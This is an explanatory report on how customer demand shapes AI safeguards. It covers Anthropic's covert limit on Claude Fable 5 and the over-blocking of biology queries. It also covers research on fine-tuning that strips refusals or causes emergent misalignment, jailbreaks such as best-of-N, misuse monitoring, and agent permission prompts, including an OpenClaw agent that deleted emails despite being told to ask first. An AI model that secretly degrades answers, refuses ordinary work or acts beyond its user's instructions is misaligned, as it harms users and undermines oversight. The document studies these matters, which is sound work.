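Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that recent models could speed up AI development. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing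 models, and the company wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break that rule.

AI researchers, developers and policy experts objected within hours, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Customers can go to another supplier after a refusal, but they may trust a deliberately weakened answer. The secrecy also cast doubt on answers Anthropic had not touched, because a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether it had been weakened. Some critics build AI models, so they also had a professional interest in unrestricted access.

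Anthropic apologised about a day after the launch, said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and warned that users might see more false positives. Willison quotes the company's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). People can probe a visible filter, for example by rewording a request until the warning disappears, so it has to be more robust. A hidden filter gives them no such feedback, which lets the company aim it more narrowly.

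The protest made the filter more transparent but did not loosen it. Anthropic still restricted the same kind of work, although Willison had wanted it to drop the category altogether, and the new version was likely to catch more harmless requests. The announcement included no figures on how well either version stopped the requests it targeted, so the effect on safety is unknown.

### Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters

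Fable 5 also launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the model's visible safeguards interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that average doesn't show how much more often they blocked people asking about biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the over-blocking became a running joke, and quotes one observer's quip that Fable 5 wouldn't explain how babies are made. Goldman reports that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

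Anthropic had said at launch that it hoped to narrow the filters as soon as possible, so the idea did not come from complaints, though they may have made the work more urgent.

Anthropic announced an 85 percent cut in biology fallbacks in August. To achieve this, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier.

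Anthropic says the update made the classifier better at distinguishing harmless questions from risky ones. Its diagram of the change also shows a smaller safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution. The margin is there to compensate for the classifier's mistakes, so a more accurate classifier can safely have a smaller one. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content, but "generally" could describe a wide range of miss rates.

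Professional biologists gained little from the update. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, though by then that model was Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for drug development.

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter before loosening it. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupted more routine programming.

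Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that many users had already complained of overly broad safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. His comment is one of the few pieces of evidence that the safeguards might cost Anthropic business.

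Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that cybersecurity interventions fell by an average of 60 percent per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Anthropic measured this against the July filter, part of the cut only reversed July's increase. However, Anthropic also expected significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's original launch, according to its *System Card* (2026).

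Some of the improvement came from the looser rule on finding software vulnerabilities. In July, Anthropic had aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search for them in any source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still bars the model from searching compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because it considers such searches more useful to attackers.

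| Change to Fable | Permitted uses | Classifier | Safety margin | Evidence on dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity | No announced change | Retrained to block a reported bypass | More harmless requests blocked | Bypass blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August, biology | Harmless uses defined in more detail | Retrained | Reduced | No miss rate published |
| September, cybersecurity | Source-code searches now allowed | Fewer blocks on defensive work | Still wide | Essentially all harmful test examples flagged |

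Anthropic's tests suggest that the September rule change gave attackers almost no new ability to find vulnerabilities. In trials on open-source software, the model behind Fable 5.1 found a vulnerability 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 79.4 percent for Opus 5, whose users could already run such searches. However, the trials may not have included the very complex vulnerabilities that worried Anthropic in July. The newer model was much better at turning vulnerabilities into attacks, with top scores on 17 targets compared with four for Opus 5, but Fable 5.1 still blocks that work.

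The result for harmful test examples is less informative than it looks, because Anthropic tests the classifier against its current rules and a search that Anthropic now permits cannot count as a miss.

### Consumers who left ChatGPT over a Pentagon deal

At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Neither decision changed what consumers could do with a chatbot, but many protested anyway, and Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) reported the protest as a boycott.

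According to data from the market research firm Sensor Tower, US users uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775 percent (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store that weekend, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28 percent on Friday and 25 percent on Saturday.

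These percentages overstate the exodus. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13 percent that Saturday, but people may use it less at weekends. Compared with a week earlier, the fall was only 2 percent. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

Claude's lead in the app store was brief. ChatGPT had regained first place by 9 March, and TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026) concluded that the surge had followed the news rather than a lasting change in habits. But download rankings fall when a surge ends, even if the new users stay. Usage figures from the data firm Apptopia suggest that many did. They show each app's share of daily US users among the seven leading chatbot apps:

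| App | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude | 1.5% | about 4% | 10% | 13.1% |

Claude's gains therefore lasted at least two months, and Apptopia found it still growing in April while the overall market shrank slightly. The number of consumers paying for Claude also rose by about 75 percent between January and mid-May, with growth continuing after a spike in March, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

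It is less clear that the dispute caused most of this growth, or that the new users came from ChatGPT. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that ChatGPT's US share had already fallen from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February, or 2.5 percentage points a month, with Google's Gemini gaining the most. Over the next two months ChatGPT lost about 2 points a month, so its decline did not speed up.

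Total daily users also grew by about 5 percent in March, according to Apptopia. For every 100 daily users in February, Claude's count rose from about 4 to 10.5, while ChatGPT's fell from 42 to about 40.6. Even if ChatGPT's entire decline came from people moving to Claude, they would account for only about a fifth of Claude's gain. More people could have switched if new users joined ChatGPT to replace them, and some people use both.

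Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl, and a new feature made switching easier by letting people import another chatbot's memory of them into Claude. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* places the steepest rise in subscribers between late January and the end of February, mostly before OpenAI announced its deal. News coverage of Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon had begun by then, so the dispute may still have contributed.

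The episode is nevertheless evidence that some consumers reward a company for restricting its customers. They were supporting limits on what the military could do, which didn't affect their own requests to Claude for a recipe or an essay plan. Some may have feared being surveilled themselves, and others may have wanted to protest against the government. Their choice is weak evidence of whether they would accept a filter that interrupted their own work.

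### Who complains, and which complaints leave a record

The Reddit post mourning GPT-4o received one upvote for every 70,000 people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could not have learned the majority's opinion from this protest. Most users may never have seen the post, so their silence doesn't show that they disagreed with it. The critics of Fable 5's hidden limit were even less typical, since few ChatGPT or Claude users train language models, and fewer still can get a company's attention with a single post.

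The speed of a company's response is also a poor measure of how strongly its customers feel, because a company may yield quickly to a small protest when the fix is easy. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because the model already existed. Anthropic took about two months to improve Fable 5's biology filter because it had to build and test a better classifier.

Unsuccessful protests are harder to find, since most disappointed users attract no reporters. Platformer mentions a mock funeral, covered by Wired, that about 200 people held in San Francisco for Claude 3 models that Anthropic had shut down. Goldman notes another wave of complaints in 2026, from developers who said that changes to Claude Code had made it worse, but such episodes usually get one sentence in a story about something else.

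Selective reporting can make protest look far more effective than it is. Suppose 10 of every 100 protests succeed, and journalists report all 10 but only five of the 90 failures. Someone counting the reported cases would conclude that two in three protests succeed, when the real figure is one in ten.

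## Business customers and adjustable safeguards

AI providers already sell businesses ways to change safeguards, so businesses seldom need to protest publicly to get a change. They can retrain a model on their own data, adjust its filters, negotiate who stores their prompts, or apply for a less restricted version. Some of these changes let through dangerous requests that the provider used to catch. Others leave detection largely in place but change who holds the data or who investigates an alert. Companies often describe both kinds of change as "flexibility" or "control", which makes them easy to confuse.

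### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own data. An insurer might supply 2,000 old claims letters, each paired with the notes staff used to write it. For each pair, the training software measures how unlikely the model was to produce the real letter from the notes, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that letter more likely. Eventually the model writes in the insurer's style without long instructions.

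The model's trained refusals depend on the same weights, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve them. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two models, then gave them 330 harmful instructions and counted how often each gave a harmful answer:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
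|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a general set of instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another general set | 4.5% → 33.8% | 0.6% → 18.8% |

The first row describes sabotage, which cost Qi and colleagues less than 20 cents with only ten examples. The other two rows matter more for ordinary businesses, because Alpaca and Dolly consist mostly of harmless requests with helpful answers. A company could train on data like this and weaken a model's safeguards without intending to or noticing.

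Fine-tuning can weaken refusals partly because safety training mainly changes how a model begins its response, as Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). A model that starts with "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, while one that starts with "Sure" tends to answer. Customers' data consist almost entirely of direct answers, so fine-tuning teaches the model to start answering straight away. The researchers preserved more of the refusals by limiting how much fine-tuning could change those opening words.

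Some harmless training data weaken a model's safeguards much more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson (2024) selected 100 benign examples that resembled harmful ones in their effect on the model's weights. Many of the 100 were lists or maths problems. After training on them, Llama 2 answered more than 70 percent of harmful requests, compared with less than 20 percent after training on 100 random examples.

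Providers responded by screening customers' fine-tuning jobs. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it ran customers' training files through its moderation tools, and it later added safety tests of the finished model. A check like this presumably stopped El and Zou from training an OpenAI model on election messages. Providers also limit which models customers can fine-tune. Anthropic's first fine-tuning service, in 2024, covered only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its range.

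Screening training data can't catch an attack whose examples are all harmless. In *No, of course I can!*, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions and then answer them anyway. The models went on to do the same with dangerous questions, and the attack succeeded 57 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 72 percent against Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid the researchers a bounty for reporting it.

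Fine-tuning can also change more than a model's refusals. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model gave malicious or alarming answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a security class. A firm that trains a model on its own old, flawed software may risk a similar effect without realising it, although few firms have code as consistently bad as the code in the study.

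Nobody screens the data when a business downloads an open model and trains it on its own machines. In February 2026, Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported that they had undone the safety training of 15 open models by training them on a single prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. Each model wrote several answers, another model scored them for compliance, and training reinforced the highest-scoring ones. In a broad test of harmful requests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fulfilled 13 percent before this training and 93 percent after it, though the training prompt mentioned neither violence nor crime.

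An insurer that fine-tunes a model to write better letters may unintentionally make it refuse less often. The insurer can reduce that risk by repeating safety tests after training. A safety classifier separate from the model also helps, since fine-tuning doesn't change it, but only if the customer can't switch it off.

### Filters that customers can lower

Some businesses have good reasons to want looser filters. A publisher of crime fiction needs violence, and a company that moderates a social network has to feed hate speech to the model in order to classify it. The large cloud companies accommodate them in different ways:

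| Service | Standard setting | Open to any customer | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Blocks content rated medium or high for hate, sex, violence or self-harm | Making the filter stricter, or blocking only the high level | Switching filters off, or having them label content without blocking it |
| Google, Gemini API | The four adjustable filters are off for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 | Turning the filters on and choosing their thresholds | Nothing in those four categories |
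| Amazon, Bedrock Guardrails | No guardrail until the customer creates one | Setting the strength of each filter, banning topics or words | Loosening the built-in limits of Amazon's own Nova models |

According to Microsoft's documentation, customers must fill in an application form for changes that need approval, and only customers Microsoft manages directly can get full control over safeguards, which in practice favours large accounts. Amazon asks businesses that want looser limits on Nova to go through their account manager. Approved businesses can relax limits on safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but not protections for children or privacy. Google also keeps some protections that developers can't adjust, including those against child sexual abuse material.

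Google's defaults suggest that it sees these filters mainly as a tool for developers, who know their audience better than it does. A children's homework app and a site for horror writers shouldn't have the same settings. The case for letting developers choose the settings is weaker for dangerous content, one of Google's four categories, because the person at risk may be someone neither the developer nor its users know.

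Turning off an outside filter leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so the effect depends on how much the two layers overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 10 percent of dangerous requests and a filter misses 20 percent of dangerous answers. If the two fail independently, 2 percent of dangerous requests get an answer with the filter on, and 10 percent do with it off. If the customer has also fine-tuned the model so that it answers 40 percent of dangerous requests, all of those answers get through with the filter off. Each change might have looked acceptable alone. In practice, the two layers probably fail on some of the same requests, so the filter blocks less than this example implies.

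Microsoft and Amazon can check the company that applies for approval, but that company may then offer its product to millions of people whom nobody has checked.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Filters check one request or conversation at a time, so they miss patterns spread across many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule to find such patterns. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and covers Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability.

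The rule made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats. It affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that had negotiated it in a contract. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that using the new models would override the agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. A company could still limit the effect by allowing storage in one workspace, using Fable 5 there, and keeping zero retention for everything else.

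Anthropic had tried to make the storage tolerable by limiting who could read the conversations and how long it kept them. Its staff could not read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Flagged content could be kept for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

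The same article reports that many businesses nevertheless declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, would not test the model because that meant handing over its secret questions. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. These buyers were not trying to get dangerous requests past a filter. A bank that objected to a stranger reading its merger plans, for example, would object even if the monitoring worked perfectly.

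Privacy law does not always require deletion, though. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a separate arrangement for American health data that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion. Hospitals that use this arrangement don't need zero retention as well. Some of the firms that described storage as impossible may have meant that approving it would be slow and expensive.

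The rule's benefits are harder to measure than its drawbacks. According to ai.rud.is' summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said in its report that it had seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who owned them, and that it had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, but they involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. These cases are good evidence that attackers work across sessions, but only weak evidence of how much the new storage helped.

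### Moving the logs to the customer

Anthropic announced its redesign of the rule, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026. Fable 5.2, a later model, still requires 30 days of storage, although news reports often described the redesign as dropping the requirement. Customers can use the old form of zero retention with this model only with Anthropic's express permission. Eligible organisations can meet the storage requirement by keeping the logs in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys.

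Anthropic found that customers generally understood the security argument and many wanted one of their own people to review the flags. Some of their files contain privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only cleared staff may read. The public beta opened on 23 November, so the interim period of zero retention lasted nearly 12 weeks, and longer for customers in later phases of the rollout.

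Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes how the beta works:

1. The customer's prompts and outputs go to storage that the customer controls.
2. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across requests. Anthropic runs them in some deployments. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud provider does.
3. When the systems find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
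4. The customer's security team retrieves the alert and investigates. It then reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

This arrangement gives customers more work and fewer features. According to Help Net Security, a bank that used to leave alerts to Anthropic now has to handle them with its own staff. Customers also pay for the storage and lose batch processing, which lets a company submit many requests together and collect the answers later. Their willingness to accept these drawbacks suggests that the privacy concern was real.

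### What self-review can miss

When customers investigate misuse on their own accounts, the loss in detection depends on who is misusing the model. If someone has stolen an employee's credentials, the customer is the victim and wants to know. The customer may also judge an alert better than Anthropic could, because it can ask whether the employee was running an authorised security test.

A company has mixed motives when its own employee, or an AI agent it deployed, has broken into somebody else's system. It will want to stop the activity, but an honest report might expose it to a lawsuit. If managers ordered the misuse, the company's own review is worthless. Vetting should keep out criminal firms that would apply just to avoid scrutiny, but it is less likely to exclude a respectable company that uses Claude's answers to train a competing model.

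Self-review can also hide an attack that spans several customers. Pogorelec cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September report, that targeted about 50 organisations and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Suppose an attacker with stolen accounts at 30 companies sends ten suspicious requests through each. Each company's security team sees only ten, perhaps too few to worry about, while an investigator who could see all 300 would probably recognise a campaign. The automated systems could still detect the campaign if they can combine signals from different customers without showing anyone the content. Otherwise, attackers have an incentive to spread their requests across many customers.

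The third drawback takes longer to appear. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers may use the stored conversations to train classifiers. When Anthropic's own reviewers read a flagged conversation, they can see why the classifier was wrong and help correct it. With self-review, Anthropic has to rely on what the customer tells it. Banks and drug companies send unusual requests, so the classifier may stay imprecise for the customers who most dislike false positives.

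These are reasons to expect some loss, but they don't show how large it is. A fair test would plant simulated attacks in the traffic of volunteer companies and compare how many each arrangement caught, how quickly someone acted, and how many alerts the customer wrongly dismissed. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design as of late summer 2026.

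Self-review probably detects less than the rule would have if every customer had accepted it. But many customers had refused the rule and either stayed on models that Anthropic did not monitor across requests or bought from another company. For them, the new system may mean more monitoring than before, along with access to a more capable model.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI previewed a similar product, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. It also scans related requests together while the content stays in the customer's storage, or on OpenAI's servers under keys that the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the main difference from Anthropic's design is that OpenAI itself receives the category and severity of each alert and can restrict an account on that basis. The customer sees the full alert and can appeal by sharing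 the conversation.

OpenAI therefore depends less on the customer's honesty, because it learns of an alert about a company's behaviour even if the company ignores it. But OpenAI has to act on a label such as "cyber, severe" without reading what happened, so it risks cutting off a legitimate security team. To appeal, the customer has to explain what happened, and may have to reveal the material it wanted to protect.

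As a fallback, OpenAI reserves the right in its developer documentation to withdraw zero retention from a customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. The customer gets written notice first, which is fair to honest companies but also alerts any that are acting dishonestly.

Competition probably influenced the timing of Anthropic's change more than its content. News of Anthropic's plan broke the day after OpenAI's preview, too soon for Anthropic to have designed a system with 100 companies in response. About two months after the storage rule took effect, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt a similar one. Anthropic's redesign still included monitoring across requests, but customers' objections helped determine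 where the logs went and who investigated the alerts.

### Looser limits for verified customers

Security teams and biologists often need answers that ordinary safeguards block, and some will accept closer supervision to get them. A defender has to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and a virologist can't study a pathogen without discussing what makes it dangerous.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that is trained to refuse less security work and can also analyse compiled programs. OpenAI warned that it might limit the use of such models under zero data retention, because it would see little of what people did with them. These customers may therefore have to give up some privacy in return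 for fewer refusals.

That same month, Anthropic began more narrowly by launching Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to an early Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The financial technology company FIS has used the project to test Anthropic's models against its own systems.

For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits selected institutions that already have a service agreement. OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and planned use. Approved researchers get more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful applications, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. It concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

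Verification reduces the share of requests that come from attackers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers send one in 200 of the public's requests for attack code but only one in 5,000 of those from verified defenders. Answering 10,000 requests from the public would then help attackers 50 times, compared with twice for 10,000 requests from verified defenders. A provider can therefore loosen a filter for the verified group even when loosening it for everyone would be too risky.

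The advantage shrinks if attackers get hold of verified accounts, which are more valuable to steal because they have looser limits. That is a strong reason to monitor these accounts across sessions. Zero retention would hinder that monitoring, so a request for both zero retention and weaker refusals deserves more suspicion than a request for either one. Trusted access can also be unfair to people who work outside institutions. Universities and banks can produce contracts and safety officers, while an independent researcher who finds flaws in open-source software may have only a good reputation.

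### Buyers who ask for more control

Some businesses want stricter safeguards than the provider's own. Azure customers can set the filter to block even low-severity content. Bedrock customers can ban whole subjects, which a bank might do to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice. For customers under its health-data arrangement, Anthropic rejects requests that use features the arrangement doesn't protect, so a hospital's programmer can't turn one on by mistake.

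Demand for monitoring seems to be growing as companies give AI agents more freedom. Anthropic reports that businesses, which have long watched for misconduct by insiders, now want help watching their agents too. Its new system can alert them when an agent exploits a software flaw to enter a database that its user never meant it to access. Anthropic has an interest in saying its customers want monitoring, but they plausibly do, since the database may well be their own.

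Providers can use this self-interest to make unpopular safeguards acceptable. Monitoring for stolen credentials and monitoring for bioweapons can use the same stored data, so a bank that agrees to the first for its own sake also helps protect the public. If customers could keep only the alerts about threats to themselves, they would have little commercial reason to pay for the rest.

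## Demand for AI agents that act without asking

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or using accounts. As a safeguard, many agents stop and ask a person for permission before they act. Buyers have a reason to remove this step, because an agent that waits for permission can't finish a job alone.

### What a pause costs and what it prevents

Buyers who want to leave an agent unattended want it to run without any permission prompts. If a developer gives an agent eight hours of work at 6 p.m. and goes home, and the agent needs permission at 6:05, it waits until morning. Cutting the number of prompts from 50 to one barely helps, because a single unanswered prompt also stops the work.

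Anthropic has published some evidence that developers produce more when an agent asks for permission less often. Its programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. In business accounts that adopted it, people using auto mode proposed about 25 percent more code changes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Keen and productive developers may have adopted it first, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference.

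Pausing for approval also limits damage. If an agent starts deleting the wrong files, a developer who sees the next prompt can stop it after one deletion. An unattended agent may spend the whole night building on the mistake. It also needs passwords and network access in advance, so an error can reach more systems. The damage may also harm people who never chose to use the agent, such as a colleague whose files it deletes.

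*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, not an inevitable result of greater ability. Providers can therefore respond to customer demand by having agents ask for approval less often, even when the underlying model stays the same.

### Five ways to control an agent

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up the old branches and fix the failing test". (A branch is a separate line of work within a software project.) The agent has to edit a file and run the tests, but it also mistakenly tries to delete a colleague's unfinished branch from a shared server and to post an internal script on a public website to get help with an error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes real cases within the company that resemble both mistakes.

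| Design | Editing the file | Running the tests | Deleting the branch | Posting the script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each action | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| List of allowed actions (here, edits and Python programs) | Allows | Allows | Asks, unless a Python program does it | Asks, unless a Python program does it |
| Isolated environment with no network | Allows | Allows | Prevents | Prevents |
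| Automated approval | Allows | Allows after a check | Should block | Should block |
| No checks | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Requiring approval for each action prevents both mistakes if the developer reads the requests carefully. The deletion is easy to miss because the developer did ask the agent to delete old branches.

A list of allowed actions saves the developer from approving the same harmless command repeatedly. But a convenient entry can allow far more than the developer intended. For example, permission to run any Python program includes permission to run one that deletes branches.

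An isolated environment, or sandbox, contains the agent whatever it tries to do, but it also stops the agent from delivering the finished repair to the shared server or downloading software it needs. Every connection the developer opens to allow this weakens the isolation, and someone has to configure each one.

With automated approval, a second model judges risky actions. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, because developers can usually undo those edits. The second model, a classifier, checks most other actions. It receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. The agent prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

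The classifier involves the same trade-off as the filters on dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower second review cut that to 0.4 percent, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. The sample contained only 52 dangerous actions, all from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words as giving more permission than they did.

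When an agent runs without checks, only the model's own training can stop it from taking a harmful action, and some models are much safer than others under these conditions. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare its models with a rival's by hiding malicious instructions in material that agents would read. With all checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time against recent Claude models and 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automated review cut its model's rate to about 6 percent, and OpenAI had updated that review by the time the results came out.

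### How often people approve, and how often they stop checking

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. These users aren't necessarily careless, since a perfectly attentive person would approve the same share if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they dislike being asked. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules allowing such commands, and many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about a percentage point a week.

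People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Part of the rise may be because people who trusted the agent from the start are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

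Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Stepping in works only while somebody is watching, and it comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction.

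The longest unattended runs, the top 0.1 percent of turns, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. They grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have become more trusting or more ambitious, though Anthropic was also improving the product.

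Besides Claude Code, Anthropic studied nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. A person was involved in 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks, but 67 percent in the most complex. A language model made these judgements from recorded exchanges, so they don't account for any human review that took place elsewhere.

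Permission prompts that would hardly bother an occasional user are a much bigger burden for programmers, who use AI agents more than typical buyers do. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### OpenClaw

Interest in agents that act alone also spread beyond the products of the large AI companies. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it under another name in November 2025. It became popular in late January 2026, and within days it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People gave it access to their email, calendars and files, although its documentation warned that no setup was perfectly secure.

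Many people starred the project without installing it, so the stars measure interest rather than use. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February to work on personal agents, which shows that a large company wanted to meet this demand, but not that it loosened any safeguards to do so.

In one widely shared mishap, an OpenClaw agent began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to get her confirmation before acting. She had to run to her computer to stop it. She believed that the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space. Software that blocks deletions until the user clicks a button would not have failed in this way, because it does not rely on the agent to keep following a request typed into a chat.

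### What people want to hand over

Most people, including most who already use AI, don't want to delegate everything to it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI. Each participant considered nine everyday tasks from a set of 45 and said how much of each an AI system should do if it could do all of it. Participants also said how much they would pay.

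| Type of task | Wanted AI to do all of it | Wanted AI to do none of it | Median monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% | $3 |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% | $5 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% | $2 |
| All nine types | 15.0% | 16.0% | $5 |

The amounts people said they would pay did not closely follow how much autonomy they wanted. The highest median was $8.99 a month, for help at work, where only 11.1 percent of answers favoured complete automation. People who wanted more automation were more likely to offer something, but among those willing to pay, wanting more automation was not associated with significantly higher offers. The payments were hypothetical, and one respondent offered $200,000. Wheeler and colleagues also did not ask people to price the same agent with and without approval prompts, so the survey can't show how much a prompt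 reduces an agent's value.

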